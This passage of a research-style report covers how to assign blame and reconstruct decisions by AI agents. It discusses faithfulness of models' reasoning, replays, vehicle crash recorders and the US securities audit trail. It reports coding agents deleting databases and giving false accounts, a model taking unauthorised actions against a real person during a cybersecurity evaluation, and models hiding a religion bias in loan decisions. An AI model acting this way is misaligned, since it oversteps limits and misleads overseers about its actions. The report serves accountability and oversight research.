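Sometimes no single step is decisive. If the agent had misread the income as €2,700, the ratio would have been 46.7%. Correcting only the income would lower the ratio to 42%, still above the 40% limit. Correcting only the policy would raise the limit to 45%, still below the 46.7% ratio. The lender would refuse the loan either way, so neither mistake would count as decisive, although together they caused the refusal. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026), a survey of multi-agent systems, notes that researchers can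 extend the definition to several steps or to a chain of causes.

Replays of an agent vary, so "would have changed the outcome" can only be stated as a probability. Even if eight of ten replays from step 5 with the current policy ended in approval, that would not prove that this run would have ended the same way.

### What this means for blame

The decisive step shows where a correction would have been enough, but not who should have made it. The agent ran the search at step 5, but it may have searched exactly as its designers intended. A rule that selected the last opportunity for a correction would identify the reviewer instead. Neither rule would identify the employee who left the withdrawn policy in the store, because that happened before the log began.

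The PocketOS case has the same problem, because the "earliest" step depends on where the record starts. Within the agent's run, the decisive step was probably its choice to delete a volume instead of asking Crane what to do. If the record started earlier, the decisive step might be the creation of a token with too much access or, earlier still, Railway's decision to let software delete volumes immediately.

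For assigning blame, it is more useful to list every point where a correction would have worked and what the people responsible could have known.

| Point | Correction | Who could have made it | What they could have known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the run | Remove the 40% policy from the store | The lender's policy staff | That the lender had replaced it |
| Step 5 | Search only policies in force | The software company, or the lender when setting up the agent | That searches can return outdated documents |
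| Step 9 | Search for policy updates as well as exceptions | The software company | That a limit can change |
| Step 11 | Check the policy's date | The reviewer | Perhaps only the ratio and the 40% limit |

On these facts, the lender's policy staff and whoever set up the search are more to blame than the reviewer. That would change if the reviewer's screen had shown a warning that the policy was out of date.

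A method that finds the right step a third of the time can't settle such questions. If the lender used it to decide which employee or supplier to hold responsible, most of its accusations could be based on the wrong step. The lender could still use the results to decide where to look first, particularly across many cases. If the method pointed to the policy search in hundreds of refusals, the lender would have good reason to check its policy store, even if many individual answers were wrong.

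## Whether a model's stated reasoning is why it acted

The two coding agents that deleted databases explained their actions only when asked, and their accounts were partly false or impossible to check. A model writes its reasoning text before acting, so that text looks like better evidence. If the lending agent's text reads "42% exceeds the 40% limit, so refuse", the lender could copy that sentence into its letter. But the Court of Justice requires an explanation of the principles actually applied, so the lender has to know whether the text is faithful. The text is unfaithful if it leaves out something that influenced the decision or gives a reason that made no difference.

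### The hint test

Researchers usually look for omissions in a model's stated reasoning by asking it a question twice, the second time with a hint that points to a different answer. In *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026), for example, the hint is a remark that the user has a particular answer in mind but isn't sure. If the model switches to the suggested answer, the hint probably caused the switch, and faithful reasoning text should mention the hint. A model that switches on 40 out of 100 questions and mentions the hint in 10 of those 40 cases scores 25%.

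Anthropic ran this test with six kinds of hint in *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025). On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it used 25% of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 mentioned them 39% of the time. According to *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), researchers had been finding similar omissions since 2023.

Those models are now old, and the test works less well on newer ones. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* that it relies on models being swayed by hints, a weakness that disappears as they improve. A model that ignores hints never switches its answer, so the test has nothing to score, even if the model's reasoning text omits other influences.

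### Influences that reach an agent through its tools

The usual test puts the hint in the user's message, but an agent gets much of its information from searches, files and e-mails. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested whether the hint's location matters in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies*. They gave 15 open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, questions where the user's views might influence the answer, such as how a county board should vote on resettling refugees. Those views appeared in either the user's message or a tool result, as either a plain summary or raw material such as e-mails and browsing history.

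Between 43% and 58% of answers followed the user's views, depending on how the views arrived. The researchers then checked whether the reasoning text recorded a decision to adapt the answer, which is a stricter test than whether it mentioned the views at all. The share of all answers that adapted without such a record is

unrecorded share = F × (1 − R),

where F is the share of answers that followed the views and R is the share of those whose reasoning text recorded the decision. If half the answers follow the views and the text records 40% of those decisions, the unrecorded share is 0.5 × 0.6 = 30%.

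All 15 models recorded the decision less often when the views came from a tool than when they came from the user's message, even though the wording was the same. The gap in R ranged from 8 to 77 percentage points. Models also recorded the decision less often when they had to infer the views from raw material. An instruction to name the source of every relevant fact did not reliably help. It narrowed the gap in the unrecorded share on seven models and widened it on four. On some of the seven, the gap narrowed mainly because the text disclosed less about views in the user's message.

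A language model judged the reasoning text in this experiment. A second judge gave higher rates for every model, but the pattern was the same, so the comparisons are more reliable than the percentages. The researchers also scripted the tool calls, so the models never chose what to look up.

The lending agent got its 40% limit from a tool at step 5. It would probably mention the limit in its stated reasoning, because its task is to apply the policy. The greater danger is that it uses a fact it should not, such as an unflattering remark in an old e-mail that a search turns up, and leaves that fact out.

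### Loan decisions with an unstated factor

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, looked for such factors without planting a hint. They tested seven models on tasks that included 2,500 synthetic loan applications, each in two versions that differed in one respect. Another model proposed the differences to test.

In one test, the versions differed by a sentence about the applicant's religion. The effect is

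Δ = (A − B) / n,

where A is the number of applications that the model approved only in the minority-religion version, B is the number it approved only in the other version, and n is the total. For Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, Δ was 3.7 percentage points in favour of minority religions, or a net difference of about 90 approvals. Religion appeared as a reason in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision changed, even though the researchers counted a response that dismissed religion as irrelevant.

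In one pair of applications, the debt-to-income ratio was a decisive problem in the model's reasoning text for the version it refused, but in the text for the version it approved, the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio. A lender who saw only one of these texts could take it for an honest explanation. A refusal letter based on the reasoning text would cite debt and omit religion, which the Equal Credit Opportunity Act bars US lenders from considering.

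The 12.4% figure probably makes the text look somewhat worse than it is. The model ran only once on each version, so some decisions changed by chance, and in those cases it had no reason to mention religion. But chance changes should not favour one side, so they do not explain the 90 extra approvals. Models also cited many of the tested factors, which the researchers left off their list of hidden influences.

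### When reasoning text is informative

Reasoning text is more trustworthy when the model could not have reached its answer without it. A model that has to combine many figures writes down intermediate results and uses them later, so the text is part of the calculation. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* cites two 2025 studies that found reasoning tends to be faithful in these conditions. It also cites evidence that models sometimes keep writing long after settling on an answer.

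The lending agent's calculation at step 8, 1,260 ÷ 3,000, is so easy that a model might not need to write anything down. If the applicant were self-employed, with two years of irregular invoices, the agent would have to add them up in writing, and a mistake in the text would probably lead to a mistake in the decision. The text would be good evidence about the income figure, but it could still omit something else that influenced the refusal. Arcuschin and colleagues note that text a model needs for a task does not have to contain everything the model used.

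The best recent evidence in favour of models' explanations comes from Mayne and colleagues. They reasoned that a faithful explanation should help someone predict what the model will do in a similar case. Eighteen models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, answered yes-or-no questions about short profiles, such as whether an employee was likely to resign, and explained their answers. Other models then predicted each model's answer for a profile that differed in at most two features, once with the explanation and once without it. The measure is

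gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

Explanations removed 11% to 37% of the error. Raising accuracy from 70% to 79%, for example, removes 9 of the 30 points of error, or 30%. A model's own explanations also helped more than those from other models that had given the same answer, even stronger models, so they seem to contain some information about the model that an outsider lacks. The researchers reached the same conclusion when they used reasoning text instead of explanations written for users.

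However, between 5% and 15% of explanations led all five predicting models to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, citing the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. Each model answered each question only once, so chance may account for some of these failures. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) warns against relying on single runs for this reason.

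These results support using a model's explanation as evidence. But a legal duty to give reasons applies to each refusal, so a lender can't satisfy it by showing that its agent's explanations are usually informative.

### Explanations for different groups of people

An explanation can also be less useful to some applicants than to others. *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* (Veldanda, May 2026) examined this with 80 scenarios from hiring, medicine, credit and law. Each scenario had two versions that differed only in the person's name or another sign of their sex, race, age or religion. Five models had to explain the decision stated in the scenario.

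The two explanations differed in length by 30 words on average, and by 13.5 words in the median pair. The average difference varied widely by model, from 12.6 words for LLaMA 3.3 70B to 74 for Qwen3 32B. Qwen3 sometimes wrote fewer than ten words for one person and several paragraphs for the other.

Veldanda reports statistically significant disparities on all eight measures, including tone, hedging and reading level. This main result is weak because it uses the size of each difference and ignores its direction, so any variation in wording counts as a disparity. The study did not compare two names from the same group, which would have shown how much explanations vary even when the group stays the same.

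The direction of the differences was mixed. Women received explanations about 17 words longer than men did. Explanations for Muslims contained fewer distinct points than those for Christians, but this finding comes from only eight scenarios. Differences by race were small. No human readers rated the explanations, so it is unclear whether the longer ones were better. Telling two of the models to ignore personal characteristics, or to explain equally well to everyone, did not significantly reduce the differences in length or tone.

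The study also shows that a model can easily justify a decision it did not make. All five models produced reasons on request, including when Veldanda asked them to justify the opposite decision.

### What a deployer can store

A lender that runs an open-weight model on its own computers can store everything the model writes, including its reasoning. A lender that buys access from a provider may get the full text of the reasoning, a summary or none of it.

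| What the lender receives | What it can store | What an investigator can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Full reasoning text | All the text the model wrote before acting | Which facts and calculations the text contains, and whether they match the log |
| A summary | A shorter version of that text | The main stated reason, but not whether a missing fact was absent from the original |
| No reasoning text | Inputs, tool calls and results | What went in and came out, but no stated reason |

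The difference between summaries and the full text of a model's reasoning matters to professional investigators. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, had both for two Anthropic models in recent tests. It used 500 runs of each model with summaries to measure behaviour, but ran each model another 100 times with full text to analyse its reasoning (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*).

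Lenders can also lose the reasoning text by accident. Qwen3 places its reasoning between special markers, and Veldanda's software removed everything between them before scoring the explanations. If a lender's software did the same before saving responses, the lender's log would contain no reasoning text.

### Replays in the AISI investigation

Replaying a case with one fact changed can test a stated reason without relying on the reasoning text, because it compares only the runs' inputs and outputs. If the model acted for the stated reason, removing the fact it cites should change how often each outcome occurs.

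UK AISI used this method after an incident in its own testing in July 2026, when Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions against a real person unconnected to the exercise during an evaluation of cybersecurity skills. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unauthorised actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs.

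In the most serious run, the model described its target as a simulated character, which would mean that its conduct resulted from a factual mistake. Järviniemi and colleagues tested this explanation by returning to a point just before one of the main actions. They removed some misleading wording from the summary of earlier work that the model was relying on, and added up to 16 clarifications, such as that the target was a real person unconnected with the exercise. They then let the model continue from that point 25 times at each of nine levels of clarification. Another program simulated the responses of the model's tools, so nothing reached the internet. Separately, they asked the model direct questions about the same situation.

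With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 began to answer more often than not that continuing would harm a real person and was outside its task. It still continued in every run, even with all 16 clarifications. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to proceed, it continued in only 3 of 25 runs. Correcting the supposed mistake did not change what the model did, although an explicit instruction did, which is strong evidence that the mistake was not why it continued.

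Järviniemi and colleagues also identified 15 kinds of invalid argument in models' answers about whether the person was real, and all 15 favoured the conclusion that the person was simulated. For example, Mythos 5 sometimes treated the year 2026 as a sign of a fake environment, although Anthropic had released the model in June of that year. The researchers suspect that training favoured reasoning that lets the model finish its task, but they lacked the training information to confirm this.

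Six of the seven models in the main comparison, including GPT-5.6 Sol, often continued in situations where they answered that continuing would harm real people. The result depends partly on the question, since the gap between answers and actions was clear in three models when the researchers asked only whether the person was real. The seventh model, Claude Opus 5.5, never continued, but it also reasoned more often that someone might be testing its conduct, so it might act differently elsewhere. All the evidence comes from cybersecurity exercises, and lending agents may behave differently.

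Even so, the investigation is a good reason not to rely on questioning an agent after a complaint. A lender could ask its agent whether a ratio of 42% justifies a refusal under the current policy, and the agent could correctly answer no but keep refusing applicants with that ratio.

### Replaying the lending agent's case

Suppose the lender runs the original application 100 times and the agent refuses it 91 times. The lender then raises the monthly income on the application from €3,000 to €3,300, which lowers the debt ratio to 38%, and the agent refuses it 22 times out of 100.

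The difference is 69 percentage points. Random variation could plausibly move that estimate by about 10 points either way, so it cannot explain the result. Income therefore strongly affects this agent's decisions on this application. The replay also supports the agent's stated reason, the debt ratio. If the agent had still refused 91 times, the lender would have had to look for another reason.

It is less certain that a higher income would have prevented the one refusal the applicant received. Suppose each original run is paired with a run that has the same chance events but a higher income. Only 22 of the higher-income runs end in refusal, so at least 69 of the 91 original refusals must become approvals. Only 78 of the higher-income runs end in approval, so at most 78 of the refusals can change. The higher income would therefore have prevented between 76% and 86% of the refusals (69/91 to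 78/91), and probably this one, though nobody can be sure.

The 22 remaining refusals need an explanation too. A ratio of 38% passes under both the old and new limits, so the debt test should not have caused them. The fraud score might be responsible, or the agent might sometimes make a mistake. The nine approvals in the original case are also worth reading, because the search may have returned the current policy in those runs.

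A replay tests only the facts that the lender chooses to change. The lender could raise the income, see refusals fall and conclude that the applicant earned too little, and still miss that the policy was out of date. To test the policy, the lender needs a separate set of runs with the original income and the 45% policy. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) counts a model's suggested change as faithful if it reverses the model's own answer, so even the misleading advice to reduce the debts by €60 could count as faithful.

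Changing a single fact is also difficult because other records contain it or depend on it. If the lender edits only the application form, the agent will still extract €3,000 from the payslips at step 4 and may treat the mismatch as a sign of fraud, so the lender has to change the payslips too. It then has to choose between reusing the fraud score recorded at step 7, which belongs to an applicant with the lower income, and requesting a new one. Reusing the score keeps everything else the same but makes the case slightly unrealistic. A new score would come from the fraud company's current model and data, which may have changed.

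Detecting small effects takes many more runs. If an agent refused half of all applicants, its refusal rates in two sets of 100 runs with identical inputs would differ by more than 3.7 percentage points about six times out of ten. A lender that tested one application this way could easily miss an effect as large as the one Arcuschin and colleagues found for religion.

Replays also become less reliable with time. Han's tests showed that a newer release of the same model can reach a different verdict on an old case, so the lender has to replay the application on the version that made the decision, using the credit file and policy text from that day. If it no longer has that file and text, it is testing a different application. If the provider has withdrawn the model, the lender can run the case only on another model, and the result is evidence only about that substitute. A lender that expects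 a dispute has good reason to run its replays as soon as the complaint arrives.

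## Crash data in automated vehicles

Investigators cannot rerun a crash the way a lender can rerun an old loan application, so they depend on what the vehicle recorded at the time. The United States adopted rules for crash recorders in 2006, long before anyone wrote rules for software agents, and lawyers have since fought over crash data in court.

### Two kinds of recorder

An event data recorder stores a few seconds of measurements around a crash, such as speed, braking and throttle position. It keeps overwriting a temporary memory and saves the contents when triggered, typically by an airbag deploying. The legal definition on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database, excludes audio and video.

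American law doesn't require carmakers to install event data recorders, but it standardises the data in the ones they do install. *Event Data Recorders* (2026), a rule from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, explains that the original standard required five seconds of data before a crash, sampled twice a second. Research then showed that recordings this short often missed critical manoeuvres at intersections or before a car left the road. The new standard requires 20 seconds at ten samples a second, or about 200 samples instead of 10.

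Carmakers objected that this would require more memory, and more backup power to finish saving the data if a crash cut the electricity. Advocates for Highway & Auto Safety, a campaign group, replied that the extra memory was small and that more than 99% of vehicles already had a recorder. NHTSA kept the new standard but gave carmakers more time. A quarter of each large manufacturer's new vehicles must comply from September 2028, and all of them from September 2031.

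The second kind of recorder, the data storage system for automated driving, records whether a person or the system was driving. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) requires one in every car with an automated lane keeping system. This system keeps the car in its lane at up to 130 km/h without further input from the driver, on roads that separate opposing traffic and ban pedestrians and cyclists. Chen and Hynd (2025), in *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval*, note that hitting a pedestrian or cyclist may not trigger an event data recorder, because the impact may be too weak to deploy the airbags. The newer data storage system is meant to record these collisions too.

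### What the lane-keeping recorder stores

Unlike Article 12 of the EU's AI Act, which leaves the contents of most logs open, Regulation No. 157 lists the events to record.

| Subject | Recorded events |
|---|---|
| Who is driving | The driver activates the system, or deactivates it with a switch or by steering, accelerating or braking |
| Requests to take over | The system asks the driver to take control because of a planned or unplanned event, a system failure, an absent, unbelted or unresponsive driver, or the driver's use of the brake, accelerator or indicator |
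| Limits on the driver | The system reduces or suppresses the driver's input |
| Emergencies | An emergency manoeuvre starts or ends; the system begins a minimum risk manoeuvre, for example because the driver has not responded |
| Collisions | The system detects a collision; the event data recorder receives its trigger signal |
| Failures | The lane-keeping system or the vehicle fails severely |
| Lane changes | A lane change starts, ends or is abandoned; an intentional lane crossing starts or ends |

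Each entry records the event, the reason for it (if the regulation lists one), the date, and the time to the nearest second. An investigator must also be able to identify the software version in use then. The recorder need not make most lane-change entries unless an emergency, a collision or a similar event follows within 30 seconds.

Suppose a car's recorder contains these four entries and nothing later:

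| Time | Entry |
|---|---|
| 14:02:10 | System activated |
| 14:31:05 | Request to take over: unplanned event |
| 14:31:09 | Emergency manoeuvre starts |
| 14:31:10 | Collision detected |

There is no deactivation entry, so the driver never took over and the system was driving when the car crashed. But the entries do not show why the system steered where it did. An "unplanned event" could be roadworks, bad weather, an approaching ambulance or a load that has fallen off a lorry. The recorder does not have to store what the sensors detected, how the software classified it or which other paths the software considered.

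Knowing who was in control can decide a legal case. In Great Britain, Chen and Hynd explain, if the record shows that a self-driving system was in control, the company authorised to answer for that system is liable instead of the person in the driving seat. However, liability is a secondary use of the recorder. The responsible UN working party agreed that the recorder's main purposes were to monitor safety and to identify when the system was in control, according to a meeting report on GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle rules.

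The regulation also requires that the data survive a crash of a set severity and that investigators be able to read it through the car's standard diagnostic port. The manufacturer must provide instructions and adequately protect the data against manipulation, including deletion. When the memory is full, new entries replace the oldest. According to a footnote, 2,500 timestamps cover about six months of use, roughly the AI Act's minimum for keeping logs. National law determines who may see the data. In the UK, for example, the Vehicle Certification Agency's *Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) and Listing of Self-Driving Vehicles* asks manufacturers how to download it and how long they will keep it.

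### The newer UN regulation

In June 2026 a UN forum approved rules for vehicles that handle the whole driving task, including vehicles without a steering wheel. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that these vehicles must have a system that stores safety-relevant data and makes it available for oversight. Manufacturers must also monitor how their vehicles perform after release and report the results.

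The main regulation is not yet in force, although UN News expected the rules to take effect in about a month. A notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object. If no more than a fifth of them do, the regulation takes effect at the end of January 2027 in the countries that accept it.

The working group's papers propose recording more of the data that could explain a vehicle's behaviour than Regulation No. 157 requires. GlobalAutoRegs' *DSSAD guidance document* recommends storing the vehicle's movements and sensor information around a collision as well as the time-stamped events. Another proposal on GlobalAutoRegs, from the drafting stage, would require camera images from seven seconds before a trigger to seven seconds after it. Such images could show a lorry's load in the lane, but investigators would still need the software's own classification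 to find out whether the car had recognised it.

*Best Practice for Data Collection for Automated Driving System Dedicated Vehicles*, from SAE, a standards body for vehicle engineers, recommends 39 data elements covering what the system "saw" and "did". Such detail matters, according to SAE's *Automated Driving System Data Logger* (2021), because without a human driver, the driving system may hold the only first-hand record of a crash. Chen and Hynd propose using detailed records to compare what a system planned to do with what it did and with what its manufacturer promised.

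### The US crash-reporting order

American regulators rely more on reports from companies than on a required recorder. Since 2021, an NHTSA order has required named manufacturers and operators to report certain crashes. The order covers automated driving systems, which do all the driving in the conditions they are designed for, and Level 2 driver assistance, which can steer and control speed while a person supervises. A crash counts if the system was on at any point in the 30 seconds before it.

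NHTSA relaxed the order in April 2025. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) sets out the present deadlines.

| Crash | Level 2 driver assistance | Automated driving |
|---|---|---|
| Someone dies or goes to hospital, an airbag deploys, or the vehicle hits a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user | Report within five days | Report within five days |
| A vehicle has to be towed away, with none of the above | No report | Report within five days |
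| Less serious crash with property damage | No report | Report the following month if damage probably exceeds $1,000, no other vehicle was involved, or the automated vehicle struck something |

The 2025 changes also removed a one-day deadline for some reports. In May 2026 NHTSA decided to keep the order in this form and asked for approval to collect reports for three more years. It also plans to turn the order into a permanent regulation. The agency expects about 9,574 reports and updates a year, at roughly two hours each. It estimates the total at 19,208 hours, down from 31,319 under the earlier version.

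Under the order, companies report what they know about a crash, including a written narrative, and must send an update if certain facts change, such as what data is available. The order does not specify what a vehicle must record. NHTSA publishes the reports after removing personal details and information that companies claim is confidential. It describes the order as an early-warning system and can demand more data once a report has raised suspicion.

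### Benavides v. Tesla

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. Autopilot was driver assistance, not automated driving, so McGee still had to watch the road. According to the law firm Hanson Bridgett (2025), he admitted that he had dropped his phone and was reaching for it. The car went through a stop sign at a T-intersection and hit a parked SUV. Local 10's *Tesla verdict rocked by hacker-recovered data in fatal autopilot crash case* (2025) reports that the crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, who was standing beside the SUV, and seriously injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

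The car had recorded the crash in detail. Electrek (2025), a news site whose account draws on the trial transcript and is highly critical of Tesla, reports that within about three minutes the car had combined sensor video, event recorder data and other streams into one file. It sent the file to Tesla's server and deleted its own copy. Police repeatedly tried to get this data. When Benavides's family and Angulo sued, Tesla said it could not find the data.

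The plaintiffs' lawyers turned to an anonymous hacker called greentheonly, known for recovering data from damaged Teslas. According to the *Washington Post*, quoted in FlowingData (2025), the hacker plugged in a flash drive with an exact copy of the Autopilot computer's contents and within minutes found the crash data, marked for deletion. A file marked for deletion usually remains intact until something overwrites it. The copy also confirmed that Tesla had received the crash data moments after the crash.

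According to PC Gamer's *Tesla claimed to have lost key evidence in wrongful death suit*, these computers routinely uploaded crash data and then marked the local version for deletion, so switching on the original near an internet connection, instead of working from a copy, could have put the evidence at risk. Electrek credits the recovery to Alan Moore, an accident reconstruction engineer whom the plaintiffs had hired. According to both accounts, the proof came from the car's computer, not from Tesla's servers.

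Tesla said it had made a mistake and honestly had not thought the data was there, according to Value the Markets' *Jury orders Tesla to pay more than $240 million*. Even if that is true, the families' access to the evidence depended for years on how well Tesla searched its own systems.

The plaintiffs' expert used the recovered data to argue that Autopilot was steering, that it gave no urgent warning before the crash, and that the car's map marked the area as restricted for automatic steering. Tesla stressed that McGee had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot's control of speed. Both accounts can be true, because the software can steer while a person controls the speed. A recorder like the one in Regulation No. 157 might have logged the accelerator override, but it would not have stored the map restriction, which was central to whether Tesla should have let the system run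 there.

In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% liable. Insurance Journal's *Digging Into Tesla’s Liability in Crash Case* (2025) puts the punitive damages at $200 million and Tesla's share of the compensation at $42.5 million, which implies total compensation of about $129 million. The claims concerned Autopilot's design and Tesla's warnings to drivers, so the award is not a finding that Tesla hid evidence. Tesla called the verdict wrong and said it would appeal.

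### The Cruise crash in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over, dragging her about six metres. Cruise never said that its data was missing.

Cruise staff knew about the dragging by the next morning, when the company began meeting officials and showing them video. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said the footage it saw ended when the taxi first stopped, and that it learned of the second movement from another agency. Cruise maintained that it had played the whole video, but nobody from the company made sure officials understood what had happened. Quinn Emanuel, the law firm Cruise hired to investigate, found that employees had meant to rely on the video without explaining it, and that connection problems had probably prevented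 some officials from seeing it clearly.

Cruise's first reports under the federal crash-reporting order described the collision but left out the dragging. The Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million, and in a separate criminal case it admitted submitting a false report and paid $500,000.

Engineers who reviewed the taxi's data found that the software had misclassified the impact as a side collision and therefore pulled over instead of staying where it was. A list of control changes could not have revealed that error. For regulators, though, the immediate obstacle was a report that omitted a movement Cruise already knew about.

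### Who should hold the data

A duty to record achieves little if a company that may be at fault is the only one that stores the record, decodes it and decides what outsiders see. In Benavides, another copy of the evidence survived inside the car. Cruise had the only full record of what its taxi's software had done, and officials found out about the omission partly because different agencies compared what they had seen.

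Manufacturers have good reasons to want some control over crash data. The data can reveal where a person went and how they drove, and video can capture bystanders who never agreed to it. One commenter on NHTSA's recorder rule asked for clear limits on third-party access. Someone who reaches the diagnostic port might also copy or erase the data. An engineering group within the IEEE, a professional association, proposed locking the port with encrypted digital keys while keeping it open to the vehicle's owner and others with a legal right to access. Detailed records can also expose trade secrets, such as how a company's software classifies objects.

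These reasons support limiting publication more than they support exclusive possession. A manufacturer can give an unredacted file to a court or regulator without posting it online. The Court of Justice of the European Union requires a similar disclosure when a company claims that an explanation would reveal a secret. Under Regulation No. 157, exported data already gives times relative to the crash, where national law requires it, instead of dates that might help identify the driver.

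Several commenters asked NHTSA for independent verification of crash reports, including cryptographic audit records. NHTSA refused, saying that checks would delay reports it wants while the evidence is fresh, and that technical design standards fall outside a reporting order. The agency also compares reports with police records, news stories and complaints. Delay is a reasonable objection to checking a first report due within five days, but a weaker objection to making companies preserve the original file and hand it over later. Cryptographic proof that a file is unaltered would not have helped much in the Tesla and Cruise disputes, which were over a file that Tesla said it could not find and a movement that Cruise left out.

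Giving other people a way to read the data would have helped more. Draft guidance in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* would make the data retrievable through a publicly available standard, whether it is stored in the vehicle or elsewhere. In vehicles with manual controls, the display would also show when the driver had switched the system on or off, so drivers could check whether it was on during a crash without asking the manufacturer. Until such rules apply, the car may hold the best independent copy of the data. Insurance Journal quotes a lawyer who advises Tesla owners to ask their insurer to put a wrecked car on hold until they know what happened.

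Unlike a crash, a loan refusal leaves no wreck to keep as evidence. If a software company hosts the lending agent, that company may have the only copy of the search result from step 5. The lender could require the company to send each log automatically to storage the lender controls, in a documented format the lender can read without the company's help. That would protect the lender in a dispute with the company, but the applicant would still depend on the lender. A rule could protect the applicant by requiring both companies to suspend deletion as soon as a complaint arrives and to give the regulator a complete copy of the logs on request.

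## The Consolidated Audit Trail in US securities markets

Even if the lender and the software company each gave a regulator a complete log, someone would still have to join the two. The Consolidated Audit Trail does this for US securities regulators every trading day. It collects reports on orders for shares and options from exchanges and brokers, and links them into a history of each order. In 2024 it took in 154 trillion events.

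### Why regulators wanted it

On 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour. Orders passed through many brokers and exchanges, and no single record covered an order's whole path. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the futures regulator published their joint account of the crash on 30 September, almost five months later.

Investigators already had several sources of data. Brokers answered requests through "electronic blue sheets", but these covered only completed trades. The brokers' self-regulator, now called FINRA, kept an audit trail for shares, and a group of options exchanges kept another. The SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026) describes merging such sources as slow and prone to error. Records can be joined reliably only if they share a field that identifies the same order, and some had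 no such field.

The SEC first proposed a single audit trail 20 days after the crash and adopted the final version, Rule 613, in July 2012. The rule required the exchanges and FINRA to write a joint plan, build one database and make their members report to it. The database had to track each order from its origin through any routing, change, cancellation or execution, and regulators had to have access to it.

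Building the system took much longer than writing the rule. The SEC's *Rule 613 (Consolidated Audit Trail)* page records that the SEC approved the plan in November 2016, and that the exchanges chose an operator in 2017 and replaced it with FINRA in 2019. The exchanges reported full implementation in July 2024. By then the system had cost more than $500 million to build, according to Accounting Today's *SEC reduces cost of consolidated audit trail*.

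### One order from start to finish

Suppose a customer asks Broker A to buy 1,000 shares. Broker A passes the order to Broker B, which sends it to an exchange. The customer then cuts the order to 800 shares, the exchange fills 500, and the customer cancels the remaining 300. The table shows the resulting reports in simplified form, with invented codes.

| Event | Who reports it | Codes in the report |
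|---|---|---|
| Broker A receives the order | Broker A | A1 |
| Broker A sends it to Broker B | Broker A | A1, R1 |
| Broker B receives it | Broker B | R1, B1 |
| Broker B sends it to the exchange | Broker B | B1, R2 |
| The exchange receives it | Exchange | R2, X1 |
| The customer cuts the order to 800 shares | Each firm, for its own part | A1, B1 or X1 |
| 500 shares trade | Exchange | X1 |
| The customer cancels the remaining 300 | Each firm, for its own part | A1, B1 or X1 |

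No report contains all the codes, so the operator matches R1 in Broker A's report with R1 in Broker B's, then follows B1 to R2 and R2 to X1. It gives the whole series one number, the CAT-Order-ID. The plan calls this method a "daisy chain". An investigator can use the number to trace the trade back to the customer's instruction without contacting either broker. Blue sheets would show only a purchase of 500 shares, not the change or the cancellation.

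Another code links orders that the same customer places through different brokers. Each broker converts the customer's social security number into an interim code and sends only that code to a separate secure system, which converts it again. This works less well for foreign customers because, as the SEC acknowledges, they may show different identity documents to different brokers and end up with several codes.

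### Clocks that disagree

Reports from different firms are hard to put in chronological order if the firms' clocks differ. Under a rule the SEC proposed in November 2026, firms would have to keep most clocks within 50 milliseconds of federal time standards, according to Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026). Clocks used only for manual orders and share allocation reports could be off by up to a second. Firms would check their clocks before markets open and again during the day, and keep the results for at least three years.

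Two clocks that meet the 50-millisecond standard can still be 100 milliseconds apart. If Broker A's clock is 40 milliseconds fast, Broker B's is 40 milliseconds slow, and the order takes 10 milliseconds to arrive, the records will show Broker B receiving it 70 milliseconds before Broker A sent it. The shared code R1 still gives the right sequence, because nobody can receive an order before someone sends it.

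### Finding and correcting errors

The operator and the firms work to a fixed timetable, which the SEC sets out as follows.

| Days after the trade | Deadline (Eastern Time) | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 a.m. | Firms and exchanges report the day's events |
| 1 | Noon | The operator tells them about errors from its first checks |
| 2 | 8 a.m. | Regulators can see the unprocessed data |
| 3 | 8 a.m. | Firms resubmit corrected reports |
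| 6 | 8 a.m. | Regulators can see the corrected and linked data |

Some errors, such as a missing price, show up in a single report, while others appear only when the operator tries to link reports. If Broker B reports receiving R1 but Broker A never reported sending it, the operator can't link the two brokers' reports, and Broker A has to find out why.

This check partly solves a problem with agent logs. Zhao proved that a log kept only by the party under audit cannot reveal what that party left out. In the audit trail, another firm's report can reveal the omission, but only when an order passes between firms. If Broker A ignored a customer's instruction and never reported it, no other firm would have a matching entry.

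Reporting both ends of each transfer also means more reports. The FIA Principal Traders Group, which represents trading firms, has urged the SEC to drop duplicate reports of orders sent to exchanges. That would save money, but there would be no second report to check the remaining one against for mistakes.

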